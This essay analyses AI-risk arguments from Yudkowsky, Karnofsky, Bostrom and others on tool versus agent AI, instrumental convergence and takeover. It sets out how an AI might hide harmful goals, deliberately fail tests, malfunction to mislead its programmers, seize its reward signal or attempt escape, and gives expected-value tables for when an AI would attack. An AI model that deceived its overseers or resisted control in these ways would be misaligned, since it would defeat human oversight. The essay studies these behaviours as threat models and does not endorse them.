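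So a planning tool will return a good plan, not the best one, and which good plan it returns depends on its search method as well as on what the user asked for. Checking that the program has the right criterion is therefore not enough to know what it will recommend. If the tool is to find better plans than humanity has found, it will also have to do original research and write its own programs, as people did with the cube. Yudkowsky endorsed one reader's summary of the reply, but a commenter noted that this last point seemed to be missing from it. The commenter added that a system that generates new ideas and writes programs for internal experiments seems both much more effective and much riskier than a chess program that runs one fixed search.

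This is a good reason to doubt that Karnofsky's first instruction stays a simple calculation as the problems get harder, but not yet a reason to expect the system to resist being switched off. Unlike a chess program, a research system would probably have a model of the outside world, but its ability to affect that world would depend on what its designers connected it to.

Yudkowsky then called four parts of Karnofsky's program "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they worked. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the results of actions, find good plans without checking every possible plan, and explain its plan to the user. In 2011, Karnofsky had thought that only prediction needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

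Explanation was the most important of these in the argument. If Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, advises you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of possible continuations. A planning tool might similarly give you a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as the tool predicts, so they have to trust the prediction.

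Karnofsky could reply that users can make a little of the protein and test it, as careful people already do with drugs. That works for plans that can be tried on a small scale, but not for a plan to reorganize a country's electricity supply in a single night, because the only way to test it is to carry it out. Google Maps is safe partly because its users know what a road is and can see at a glance if a route goes far out of the way. The more a tool's plans improve on what its user could have thought of, the less the user is protected by checking them.

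### The patient who asks for a cheap cure

One answer is to require the tool to give plans that people understand. Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will respond by killing himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the report accurate.

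Yudkowsky thought the obvious fixes would also fail. If the machine's criterion is the accuracy of what it tells people, a self-fulfilling prophecy scores very well. If the criterion is a good outcome, the machine may tell the patient something false to get him to do what it counts as good. If the criterion is the patient's happiness, the machine has reason to talk him into taking drugs.

But is this machine a tool in Karnofsky's sense? It depends on what the program ranks.

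| What the program ranks | What comes first | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Things the patient could do, by their results | Suicide, which is certain to work and costs nothing | The word "suicide" at the top of a list, so he rejects it and rewords his question |
| Messages the program could display, by what the patient does after reading them | The report that he will soon die | What looks like an honest prognosis |

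The first program's criterion is as bad as the second's, but it does no harm if the patient reads the list sensibly. The second program treats its messages as actions and displays the one with the best consequences. That makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition, even though it can act only through a screen. So the example shows the danger of an agent that acts by displaying messages, and Karnofsky had already agreed that agents were dangerous.

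He and Yudkowsky came close to saying this in the comments. Karnofsky specified that his tool would display its plans with a fixed procedure that no utility function controls. Yudkowsky doubted that such a procedure could cope with a superhuman plan, which would have too many parts to list. Something must therefore decide which parts to mention and how to describe them. He suspected that this can't be done well without predicting which statements people will understand or misunderstand. A program that does that chooses its messages by their effects on the reader, which moves it from the first row of the table towards the second.

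If Yudkowsky is right, displaying plans to people brings back a kind of agency as the plans get more complicated. This agency is limited, because a program can choose its words to give the reader accurate beliefs without choosing them to influence what the reader then does. Designers could also compare the reader's beliefs with a forecast that the program made *before* it chose its message, so that it would gain nothing by making the message come true. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read directly, but said that this would at the least be hard.

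### The argument over AIXI

Karnofsky wanted a more precise case to argue about, so he proposed AIXI, an example the institute had often used. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Yudkowsky had written that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button.

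Karnofsky suggested turning it into a tool. The program would use Hutter's equation to calculate the best policy, print the policy in readable form, and let users ask how it would affect anything they cared about. It would contain no instructions for carrying the policy out. If the policy looked destructive, users would change the criterion and try again. If it looked safe, they would carry it out by other means, and they would consider automating more of the process only after many successes. Karnofsky claimed this would be better than developing a theory of Friendly AI before anyone had a working AGI to experiment on.

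Yudkowsky replied that AIXI couldn't do this even with unlimited computing power. Its programs only predict the inputs AIXI will receive, such as whether the next signal will be a 1 or a 0. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of, and nobody could identify the part of either that represents a person. The user therefore couldn't ask AIXI to bring about anything in the outside world, only a pattern in its inputs. The plan it printed would be a string of raw control signals.

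A program asked about a plan's effects must leave out nearly all of them to give a useful answer, because every action has an enormous number of effects. Choosing which to include requires information about what people care about. Suppose a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everybody's music. A program that has no information about how much people value their music might leave this loss out of its answer, even if it had no goal of deleting the music.

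Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded hard, but noted that ordinary software developers had repeatedly solved similar ones. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and does calculations he could not have understood from a printout, yet makes good predictions about real roads and shows them on a map he can read. He asked why this should stop working with AGI.

Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is "not playing in the same league" as the human brain in complexity. He preferred the example of the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It combined 107 different algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out and used them to improve it. He asked the institute for detailed examples of software that developers couldn't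 build by the tool approach. Another commenter suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software, but these show only that engineers prove more in advance when mistakes are serious.

In 2012 a critic was already offering well-behaved software as evidence, and Yudkowsky replied that it was too simple to count. Yet he used the Netflix program and present-day neural networks as evidence that AI systems are hard to understand. These positions are consistent if software gets steadily harder to understand as it gets more capable. Similarly, if a 5-tonne lorry cracks a bridge, we should expect trouble from a 20-tonne lorry, but if the 5-tonne lorry crosses safely, that gives much less reassurance about the heavier one. Yudkowsky asserted more than he argued that understanding gets harder with capability, and Karnofsky's request for examples was fair.

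### Did Yudkowsky's reply need a threshold?

Yudkowsky writes about a "smarter-than-human" planner, but he never says that a tool becomes unsafe at that level or any other. His examples depend on how the machine compares with its user. In one, the user has to trust the tool's plan for curing cancer because it is too complicated to check. In another, a patient dies because the machine predicts his reaction and he doesn't see through its message. In both cases the machine has to be better than its user at something. That is a much lower requirement than being more powerful than humanity, and human con artists meet it with many of their victims.

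That is enough to harm a patient, but not to cause the catastrophe in Karnofsky's summary, where nobody on Earth can stop the machine. For a tool to cause that, people would have to carry out a very ambitious plan without anyone noticing what was wrong with it, or someone would have to use the tool to gain control of everyone else. Yudkowsky's reply therefore assumes that the conditions for harm become more demanding as the harm gets larger, and he gives no figures for them.

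He also relaxes the agency condition without quite dropping it. His planner still has to search for outputs that score well, and in his most alarming examples the score depends on what people do with the output. But it doesn't have to carry out its own plans, want to survive or have any goal that lasts beyond the current question. Omohundro's drives don't follow from these weaker requirements, because a program that ranks plans for the patient has no more reason to guard its off switch than Google Maps has.

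Yudkowsky also thought that tools and agents differed in how dangerous they were. He rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. His reply lists several choices that change the risk, including whether the AI can modify itself and whether a human reviews its plans before anyone carries them out. Karnofsky's whole proposal depended on human approval achieving a lot. Yudkowsky admits that he had thought a good deal about what such approval achieves and hadn't made much progress in describing it precisely.

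Karnofsky accepted that AI could become very powerful but denied that this would give it goals. Yudkowsky answered that a very powerful tool would be dangerous even without goals. This defended his institute's concern with advanced AI but gave little new support to the second step of the summary, which Karnofsky had attacked. Yudkowsky suggested that this step needed less defending than Karnofsky thought, because the institute existed to find out which designs were safe and would want largely the same experts to build a tool.

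### Why people connect tools to the world

The other defence of the second step is that people will make agents on purpose. Tallinn had argued in 2011 that groups with competing tools would be under pressure to minimize the time their machines spent waiting for humans, and that the simplest way to do this is to let the machines act without approval. Yudkowsky added that most software already works this way. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, stability control adjusts a car without the driver's, and trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order. He thought programs like Google Maps, which leave the decision to the user, seem typical because they are the ones people see.

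In his own answer to Karnofsky that summer, Muehlhauser made the related point that six teams might be careful enough to build only tools, but the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. If each of seven teams independently has a 90% chance of building only tools, the chance that they all do is $0.9^7$, or about 48%.

Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He replied that someone who releases an agent to gain power over rivals is ignoring the conventional wisdom about safety, and wouldn't slow down to use a theory of Friendly AI either. The right response, he argued, would be security measures to stop such people. This is a fair criticism of the institute's plans in 2012, but in making it Karnofsky gives up the prediction that AGI will run as a tool without enforcement.

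Bostrom took up the question in *Superintelligence*, where he divided advanced AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended aims on their own. He discussed tools as a further possibility. He was friendlier to oracles than Yudkowsky was, but he saw two ways a tool with a very powerful search could go wrong. It might find a solution that satisfied the user's formal criterion in a way the user never intended, as the Outcome Pump did. Or its search might become so sophisticated that the program had to start planning how to conduct it. A good plan for a long search might include getting more computing power, and a program that makes and follows such plans is behaving like an agent.

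The second possibility fixes the weak point in *Dreams of Friendliness* by making the change from search to agency depend on ability. The tool may acquire goals that nobody added, but only once its search passes some level of sophistication. This leaves open what that level is and whether goals must appear above it. And if the program has no way to obtain computing power, it can't carry out its plan.

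In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the pressure to build agents comes from more than commercial impatience. An agent saves the time and cost of having a human approve each step, and acting also makes a system better at thinking. It can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, and a system that leaves these choices to people will learn more slowly. On this view, even developers who want only good answers will end up building agents. His argument doesn't depend on a threshold of power, since a fairly weak system can also benefit from choosing its own data.

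Karnofsky later changed his mind about how important the risk was, and by 2016 he was directing philanthropic money towards reducing it, but this doesn't settle who was right about tools. Gwern judged in 2021 that his own argument had held up. He pointed out that promises to keep a human in charge of every military drone had weakened within a decade, and that language models such as GPT-3 had made it very hard to distinguish tools from agents.

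Language models fit parts of both positions. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, much as Karnofsky's program took in data and printed a prediction. To make it an agent, developers add a program that carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back in. This added program is Tallinn's master program, and it is nearly as short as he said it would be. The same model can therefore run as an adviser or as an agent, which supports Karnofsky's claim that one can separate planning from execution, but the separation lasts only as long as the people using the model want it to.

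Karnofsky was less accurate in picturing a tool that shows its reasoning as openly as a map. Language models learn from data, and their developers can't inspect the finished network to find the reasons for an answer. Yudkowsky had warned in the comments that neural networks have this problem. Karnofsky's worst prediction was about people. He wrote to Tallinn that humans don't connect software to something that acts until they are "very confident in the safety of doing so", but OpenAI had given hundreds of agents the means to act before those agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

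## Did Bostrom's argument need a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that a tool might become an agent once its search grew sophisticated enough. But for most of his argument he starts with systems that already have goals, and asks what they would pursue and whether they could get it. The instrumental convergence thesis addresses the first question, and a system needs much less ability for the thesis to apply to it than to cause a catastrophe.

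### Which agents does the convergence thesis cover?

Bostrom stated the thesis in his 2012 paper and repeated it in the book with small changes. His summaries of the thesis in both texts don't quite match it.

| Where he says it | Which agents | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, 2012 | Agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence" | They "will" pursue similar intermediate goals |
| Sentence introducing the thesis, 2012 and 2014 | "almost any intelligent agent" | "likely" |
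| The thesis, 2012 | "many intelligent agents" | "likely" |
| The thesis, 2014 | "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" | "likely" |
| Opening of the chapter, 2014 | "superintelligent agents" | "will" |

Bostrom writes "will" in both summaries but "likely" in the thesis. The summaries are also the only entries in the table that set a level of intelligence, which he raised from "sufficient" to superintelligent by 2014. Someone who read only the opening of the book's chapter would think the thesis was about superintelligences. The thesis covers "a wide range" of final goals and situations, not all of them, but it doesn't exclude any agent for being too weak.

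Bostrom focuses mainly on a superintelligent agent because more intelligence makes an agent more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons. This doesn't limit his thesis to superintelligences, just as a physics teacher who starts with a puck on ice because friction hardly affects it doesn't limit the laws of motion to ice. Bostrom also applies the thesis to human beings to explain its qualifications, which would make no sense if it covered only superintelligences.

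So the "sufficient level of intelligence" in the abstract most likely means enough to recognize the relevant instrumental reason. An agent's chance of recognizing it rises gradually with intelligence, so the thesis doesn't suddenly begin to apply at a particular level.

Bostrom uses "intelligent" to mean skilled at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends, so the thesis doesn't cover a system that has no such skill or no ends. By his definitions, then, it applies only to agents, but they need only modest intelligence. In the book he added that a superintelligence could be *harder* to predict, because there may be instrumental reasons that nobody has thought of and that an agent would discover only at some very high level of intelligence.

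In a note to his 2012 paper, Bostrom reports Omohundro as arguing that "all advanced AI systems are likely to exhibit" the basic drives. Bostrom keeps Omohundro's word "advanced" but drops "sufficiently", which makes the limit on ability look vaguer than in the original. Bostrom's own thesis refers to many intelligent agents, so it covers less advanced systems but doesn't claim to hold for every member of any group. He says that his treatment differs from Omohundro's in some substantial ways, but he doesn't list them in the note.

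Bostrom spells out only one complaint, which is that the word "drive" suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that most people have good reason to fill out their tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The comparison also shows that his thesis requires an agent that understands the consequences of its actions. People file their taxes because they understand what will happen if they don't, whereas the insects Omohundro mentioned flee from predators without any such understanding.

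### When the intermediate goals stop being useful

Bostrom discusses five convergent goals and gives exceptions to each. Most of the exceptions have nothing to do with how able the agent is.

An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its goal concerns the future. Even then, it may not care about the particular machine it runs on, because a copy with the same goal would do just as well. In 2012, Bostrom wrote that "even agents" with no intrinsic interest in survival would value it as a means under a fairly wide range of conditions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed "even agents" to "many agents".

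For software that can copy itself, keeping its final goals is more fundamental than survival, but an agent can have reasons to change those goals. If others can inspect its goals and will deal with it only if it truly values keeping its word, it may do best to acquire that value. It may also want to become more compassionate, or to drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. Omohundro had also listed this last exception. The exception about deals should matter most to weak agents, since an agent that can take what it wants has less need for others' trust.

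Bostrom makes a much weaker claim about cognitive enhancement than Omohundro did. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs, but an agent that never meets one loses little by being inconsistent. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

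Better technology also has drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it, and it isn't better for everyone. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good reasons. Even an agent that ruled the world might avoid some inventions, such as those that would make a rebellion easier.

Bostrom makes much depend on an agent's ability only when he discusses resources. He argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to gather far more than a modest amount, even without the desire for status that often leads people to gather more than they need. It could launch a single spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and those copies could gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Almost any goal would justify that launch. But he says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find it not worth using what they have to get more. The same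 may be true of agents whose rivals are about as powerful as they are.

Suppose the sand-counter could get a second computer by giving up ten hours of counting, and the computer would save it six hours. It should stick with the computer it has. If it became so good at acquiring computers that each took only a minute, it should get as many as it can use. The thesis as a whole applies to agents of any ability, but only agents that are good enough at acquiring resources have reason to do so without limit, and Bostrom's argument about catastrophe depends on unlimited acquisition.

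### Is the default outcome doom?

Bostrom makes that argument in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". He opens it by recalling the orthogonality and convergence theses. He writes that in weak agents "these things do not matter much", since people can keep such agents in check and the agents lack the means to cause serious harm.

Here Bostrom states a condition for harm. He says that little will come of it if a weak agent has bad goals or a reason to protect itself, without denying that it could have either. He repeats the point a few pages later, writing that the fallout is limited when a weak system malfunctions.

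The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. It could then form a *singleton*, an agency with no serious opposition, and shape the future as it liked.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will care about people. It is technically easier to build a machine that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, so without a special effort it may have a goal like that.
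3. By the convergence thesis, such a machine would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goals.
4. Human beings might be a threat. They are certainly made of useful atoms, and they need many other local resources to survive.
5. Humanity could therefore easily become extinct, and quickly.

The argument also assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a reader's reconstruction of the book, makes this the first premise.

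Bostrom assumes a powerful machine from the first step of his argument. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states this as a separate premise, "Superpower", that the machine has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The assumption is easier to miss in other summaries. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the argument he is criticizing as the claim that agents with many different goals will be motivated to seek power, "thereby disempowering humanity". But that motive would disempower humanity only if the agent also had the means to act on it, a condition that the word "thereby" leaves implicit.

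Bostrom hedges almost every step of his argument. The machine "may" shape the future, "could easily" have an inhuman goal, and "would likely" have reason to gather resources without limit. If each of these had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 22%. He concludes that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", which is compatible with a figure like that. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, complains that people often discuss such arguments as if they showed that disaster is likely rather than merely possible.

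### What if no AI gets that far ahead?

Like Yudkowsky's harm condition, a decisive strategic advantage depends on everyone else's abilities as well as the machine's. Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" in research or economic production only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time. A superintelligent machine would have neither if a dozen others were just as good.

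An agent without opponents can do a great deal with very little technology. Bostrom suggests that people who had only stone axes and fire might already have had enough to spread to the stars eventually, if a single wise and patient agency had directed them and nobody had opposed it.

If the first superintelligence has equally powerful rivals, the conclusion no longer follows, because the rivals might stop it. It would also have an incentive to respect laws and contracts, which Bostrom says can't restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage because they rely on a balance of power. The third step is also weaker, because he admits that agents with powerful rivals may have less reason to expand. People wouldn't necessarily be safe, since several machines could keep the peace among themselves and divide up the farmland. But showing that they would do this requires another argument about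 how machines treat one another.

An AI might instead have a decisive advantage without being a superintelligence. It might be worse than people at surgery and poetry but unbeatable at planning and at breaking into computers. If that is enough to dominate the world, the other steps of Bostrom's argument apply unchanged. Its abilities might also become less uneven. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of an earlier chapter, notes that an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills.

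*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, gives some reason to think that a modest lead can be enough to gain control. Portuguese captains with gunpowder artillery and better navigation extracted favourable terms from regions far richer and more populous than Portugal. A modest advantage in technology and organization let relatively few Norman knights dominate larger societies. But these conquerors lived off the people they conquered, so they needed them alive. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations has the same reason to keep them alive, so to cause human extinction it would also have to be able to manage without them.

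The argument for doom therefore needs an AI that has a decisive advantage and no longer depends on people, and a superintelligence is only the most obvious candidate. Bostrom thinks one project is likely to gain such an advantage if machines go from roughly human ability to superintelligence quickly or fairly quickly, but he doesn't claim this for a slow transition. Someone who agrees with Hanson that many machines will advance together can reject the first step, that one machine gains a decisive advantage, and still accept the rest of the argument.

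Bostrom sometimes assumes more power than his examples need. In one, a trainer rewards an AI for doing what the trainer wants. Bostrom writes that this fails once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because it can then seize control of the reward mechanism. But the AI only needs access to its own score to do that. A program that finds a way to edit the file holding its score can do it while people can still switch the program off.

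### Objections to the other steps

One objection to the second step is that a really intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers that by intelligence he means skill at planning and prediction, which doesn't include good judgement about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

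Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist in our universe, and that if people can build an AI with human-level intelligence, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals.

A better objection, which also applied to Turner and colleagues' theorem, is that developers don't choose goals at random. Bostrom replies that someone in a hurry will choose a simple goal. A program can easily check how many digits of pi it has stored, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing. This is a good reply if programmers write the goal themselves. He adds that simple goals are easier for an AI to *learn*, but he gives little support for this, and how easy a goal is to learn would depend on what the AI learns from.

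Bostrom argues that the third step applies even to modest goals, which might seem to give the machine a point at which to stop. A machine asked for exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, because it might have miscounted or imagined making them. It can therefore always raise its chance of success slightly by counting again or by building more computers to think about the problem.

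Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has made a million paperclips, and another count would make it 99.99999% sure. It should count again if counting has no downside. But if its goal also penalizes each count as much as a 1-in-100,000 drop in its chance of success, it should stop, because another count would improve that chance by less than one in a million. Bostrom allows for this. In 2012 he wrote that an agent with a limited goal could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost", and in the book he makes an exception for goals that penalize far-reaching effects. So his reply applies to the simplest version of a modest goal but not to every version.

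Bostrom is also wary of a machine that accepts any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. The first such plan it finds might be the most extreme one, and it would then have no reason to look for a gentler one. This could happen, but he doesn't show that it is likely.

Even a superintelligence that takes over might not kill everyone. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) suggests that a curious one might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab" while it mined other planets. That would refute the prediction of extinction, but it would still be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition also covers permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential, and people kept in a lab would have lost control of their future.

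### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" if it causes an existential catastrophe, and points out that humanity can suffer at most one, because it would have no chance to try again. Developers therefore can't learn about malignant failures from past examples. They can instead watch weaker systems, and test each new system in a closed environment, or "sandbox", before releasing it. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to explain why these methods might not work.

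1. An AI has a final goal that its makers wouldn't accept if they knew about it.
2. It is intelligent enough to work out that they will release it if it seems friendly, and will shut it down or change its goal if it doesn't.
3. It therefore behaves well, just as a friendly AI would, and it gets better at this as it becomes more intelligent.
4. Its makers see its behaviour improve with each increase in intelligence, so they trust it with more.
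5. When it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it takes control without warning and pursues the goal it had all along.

Bostrom adds a story about why nobody would see this coming. Over several decades, companies put AI into trucks, trains and military drones. When accidents happen, investigators trace them to the AI's errors of judgement, engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer, so when a far more capable system behaves well in its sandbox, they see no reason to stop.

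The data in the story are accurate, and the conclusion was true of every system up to then. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

Bostrom had this idea well before his book appeared. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn's record of their May 2011 phone conversation, Tallinn quoted nearly the same sentence and credited it to Bostrom. Tallinn was arguing that people shouldn't treat the pleasant results of past technology as an excuse for waiting. So the turning point was part of the argument years before well-behaved language models existed, and wasn't added to explain them away.

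Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the argument briefly, using the example of a machine that calculates pi. The machine might promote human welfare for as long as doing so gets it the most digits. If it ever expected to get more digits by destroying the human species, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

In the book, the AI may have no interest in surviving. If it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in the replacement. Or it might fail some intelligence tests on purpose so that its capabilities don't alarm anyone.

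In another version, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose goal was smiles, but Bostrom adds that if the AI has the idea too early, it hides it until neither the sponsor nor anyone else can resist.

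### What does it predict for weak systems?

Bostrom's claim about concealment is the clearest candidate in these texts for a stated threshold. He writes that an unfriendly AI "of sufficient intelligence" will reveal what it is only when it no longer matters whether people find out. The word "only" makes the claim exclusive, as it does in the report that only heavy lorries will damage the bridge. The claim is false if a sufficiently intelligent AI shows its hostility while people can still stop it.

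"Sufficient intelligence" is a separate condition from sufficient strength. If the sand-counter can't foresee how people will react to it, it has no reason to pretend. It will pull up the beach umbrellas to get at the sand beneath them, and its owner will notice. Once it can foresee this, it will leave the umbrellas alone until nobody can stop it from taking the beach. In Bostrom's definition, an AI behaves cooperatively "while weak", but his reasoning supports this only for a weak AI that is already intelligent enough to foresee how people will react.

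Shulman's comparison between attacking and cooperating shows why the change is abrupt. Suppose the sand-counter gains 100 from a successful takeover, loses 50 from a failed one, and gets 10 by cooperating. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 40%, because at 40% an attack is worth $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 50 = 10$, the same as cooperating.

| Its chance of success | What attacking is worth | What it does |
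|---|---|---|
| 5% | −42.5 | Cooperates |
| 20% | −20 | Cooperates |
| 39% | 8.5 | Cooperates |
| 41% | 11.5 | Attacks |
| 80% | 70 | Attacks |

The system's chance of winning increases nearly eightfold between the first row and the third, but its owner sees no difference. If that chance rises by two more percentage points, the system attacks. Anyone extrapolating from its past behaviour would predict further cooperation.

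The 40% figure depends on the payoffs, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. An AI with little to lose may attack while it is still weak, as in Shulman's comparison, and Bostrom allows in a note that an AI might rationally take a gamble that will probably fail. People will usually defeat such an AI and learn something from the attempt.

This also explains when good behaviour is poor evidence. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that her AI has a harmful goal. A friendly AI would pass her test 99% of the time. If a harmful one is too simple to pretend, it might pass only 20% of the time. When the AI passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to

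$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 17\%.$$

But if a harmful AI is shrewd enough to pass 98% of the time, the same result lowers the chance that the AI being tested is harmful only from 50% to 49.7%.

So despite the possibility of a treacherous turn, good behaviour by a system that can't pretend is decent evidence about its present goal. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable successor will do, because the successor may have learned a different goal or may think of something like the electrodes.

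An escape attempt doesn't prove that an AI has a harmful goal. Bostrom notes that even a friendly AI might find it useful to devise escape plans, since an AI that wanted to promote people's interests might be making a mistake if it let them shut it down.

### Would a clumsy AI give itself away?

The best objection to the treacherous turn, it seems to me, is that an AI probably won't be an expert liar when it first thinks of lying. There should be a period when it is intelligent enough to want to deceive people but still bad at it, and people ought to catch it then.

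In the example, the sand-counter compares 40% with its estimate of its chance of winning, which a clumsy AI may get wrong. If its true chance is 5% but it believes it is 50%, it attacks and nearly always loses. Suppose people are running 1,000 weak AIs with harmful goals, and each independently has a 1% chance of making such a mistake. The chance that none of them attacks too early is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. People would therefore have seen several failed attacks long before any AI could win.

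Bostrom has three possible replies. The first is his claim that a smart enough AI would realize its programmers might be monitoring its internal workings and would adjust its thinking accordingly. That describes an AI that is already an expert, so it doesn't answer the objection about the period before the AI becomes one. The second is that this period could be very short if AIs improve quickly, but this reply depends on fast improvement, as did the first step of the argument for doom. The third is that the AI with the happy sponsor reveals nothing early because it hasn't yet thought of anything worth hiding.

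The 1,000 AIs also may not be independent. If they are copies of one program, they may all make the mistake or all avoid it. There would then be about a 99% chance that nobody sees an early attack.

The most worrying reply comes from Bostrom's story about the trucks and drones, in which people see things go wrong and treat each incident as an error to fix. If an AI made a clumsy attempt to copy itself to another computer, its developers might train it until it stopped trying. Its record would improve whether they had removed the goal or only the clumsiness, and they couldn't tell which from the record alone.

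Still, this reply is weaker than the original claim, because it allows that AIs may reveal harmful goals while people can still stop them. The danger then depends on how people respond. A weak AI that tries to deceive its makers and fails would count against Bostrom's "only" if it was intelligent enough to realize it should wait. It would also be evidence that AIs can acquire goals their makers don't want, which is necessary for the second step of his argument for doom.

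## Did writers between 2012 and 2019 state the conditions more clearly?

Bostrom's book takes several chapters to argue from intelligent machines to catastrophe. Yudkowsky's institute usually had a page or two, so from 2012 its writers repeatedly summarized the argument as a short list of claims. Anyone writing such a list has to decide whether "the machine will be far more powerful than people" is a separate claim or part of another. The lists, and the replies of people who rejected them, date from before language models mattered, so nobody can have worded them to explain those models away.

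### Power and goals as separate claims

In the abstract of *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm write that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that we couldn't stop it from achieving its goals. If that happens and its goals differ from ours, the result could be disastrous. They illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", which will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. They attribute this outcome to the genie's unprecedented power combined with its literal reading of instructions; without the power, the literal reading would do little harm.

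A footnote excludes "today's reinforcement learning agents", programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It gives two reasons. Such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal, and it might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. The second reason is an onset condition, the same one that Omohundro's chess robot fails if its model of the world leaves out the switch. But the condition is easy to miss in a footnote, and it excludes reward-seeking agents only while they don't model themselves.

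A year later the institute, by then renamed MIRI, published a longer list, *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). MIRI claimed that a sufficiently smart AI can improve itself rapidly, minds can have almost any preferences, most goals lead to the same intermediate goals, and human values are both complex and fragile. "Fragile" means that getting a value system 90% right doesn't secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. Only the claim about rapid improvement contains the word "sufficiently", meaning smart enough to turn each gain in ability into further gains. The claim about intermediate goals has no such qualifier.

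MIRI says that a very smart AI would take care to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself, as Omohundro had predicted. But runaway self-improvement might begin with AIs "substantially less smart than that", which rewrite themselves by some crude method such as a genetic algorithm and lose their original preferences along the way. So an AI might start becoming enormously powerful before it was able to protect its goals. This would reverse the order in most of these texts, where a drive appears before the danger does.

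Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduces the list to four theses and draws his conclusion from them "in combination". He limits the thesis about intermediate goals to "instrumentally rational agencies", which makes agency a stated condition of that thesis. He also supports the orthogonality thesis by describing a program that can work out how many paperclips each possible action would lead to. Connecting the program's answers to a motor would produce a machine that seeks paperclips. This is the same idea as Tallinn's master program, and it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine.

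Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a much shorter version on the website Edge in 2014. He wrote that any "sufficiently capable intelligent system" will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its assigned task. Like Omohundro, he didn't say how capable the system must be. He also made a point that hardly depends on capability, which is that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values.

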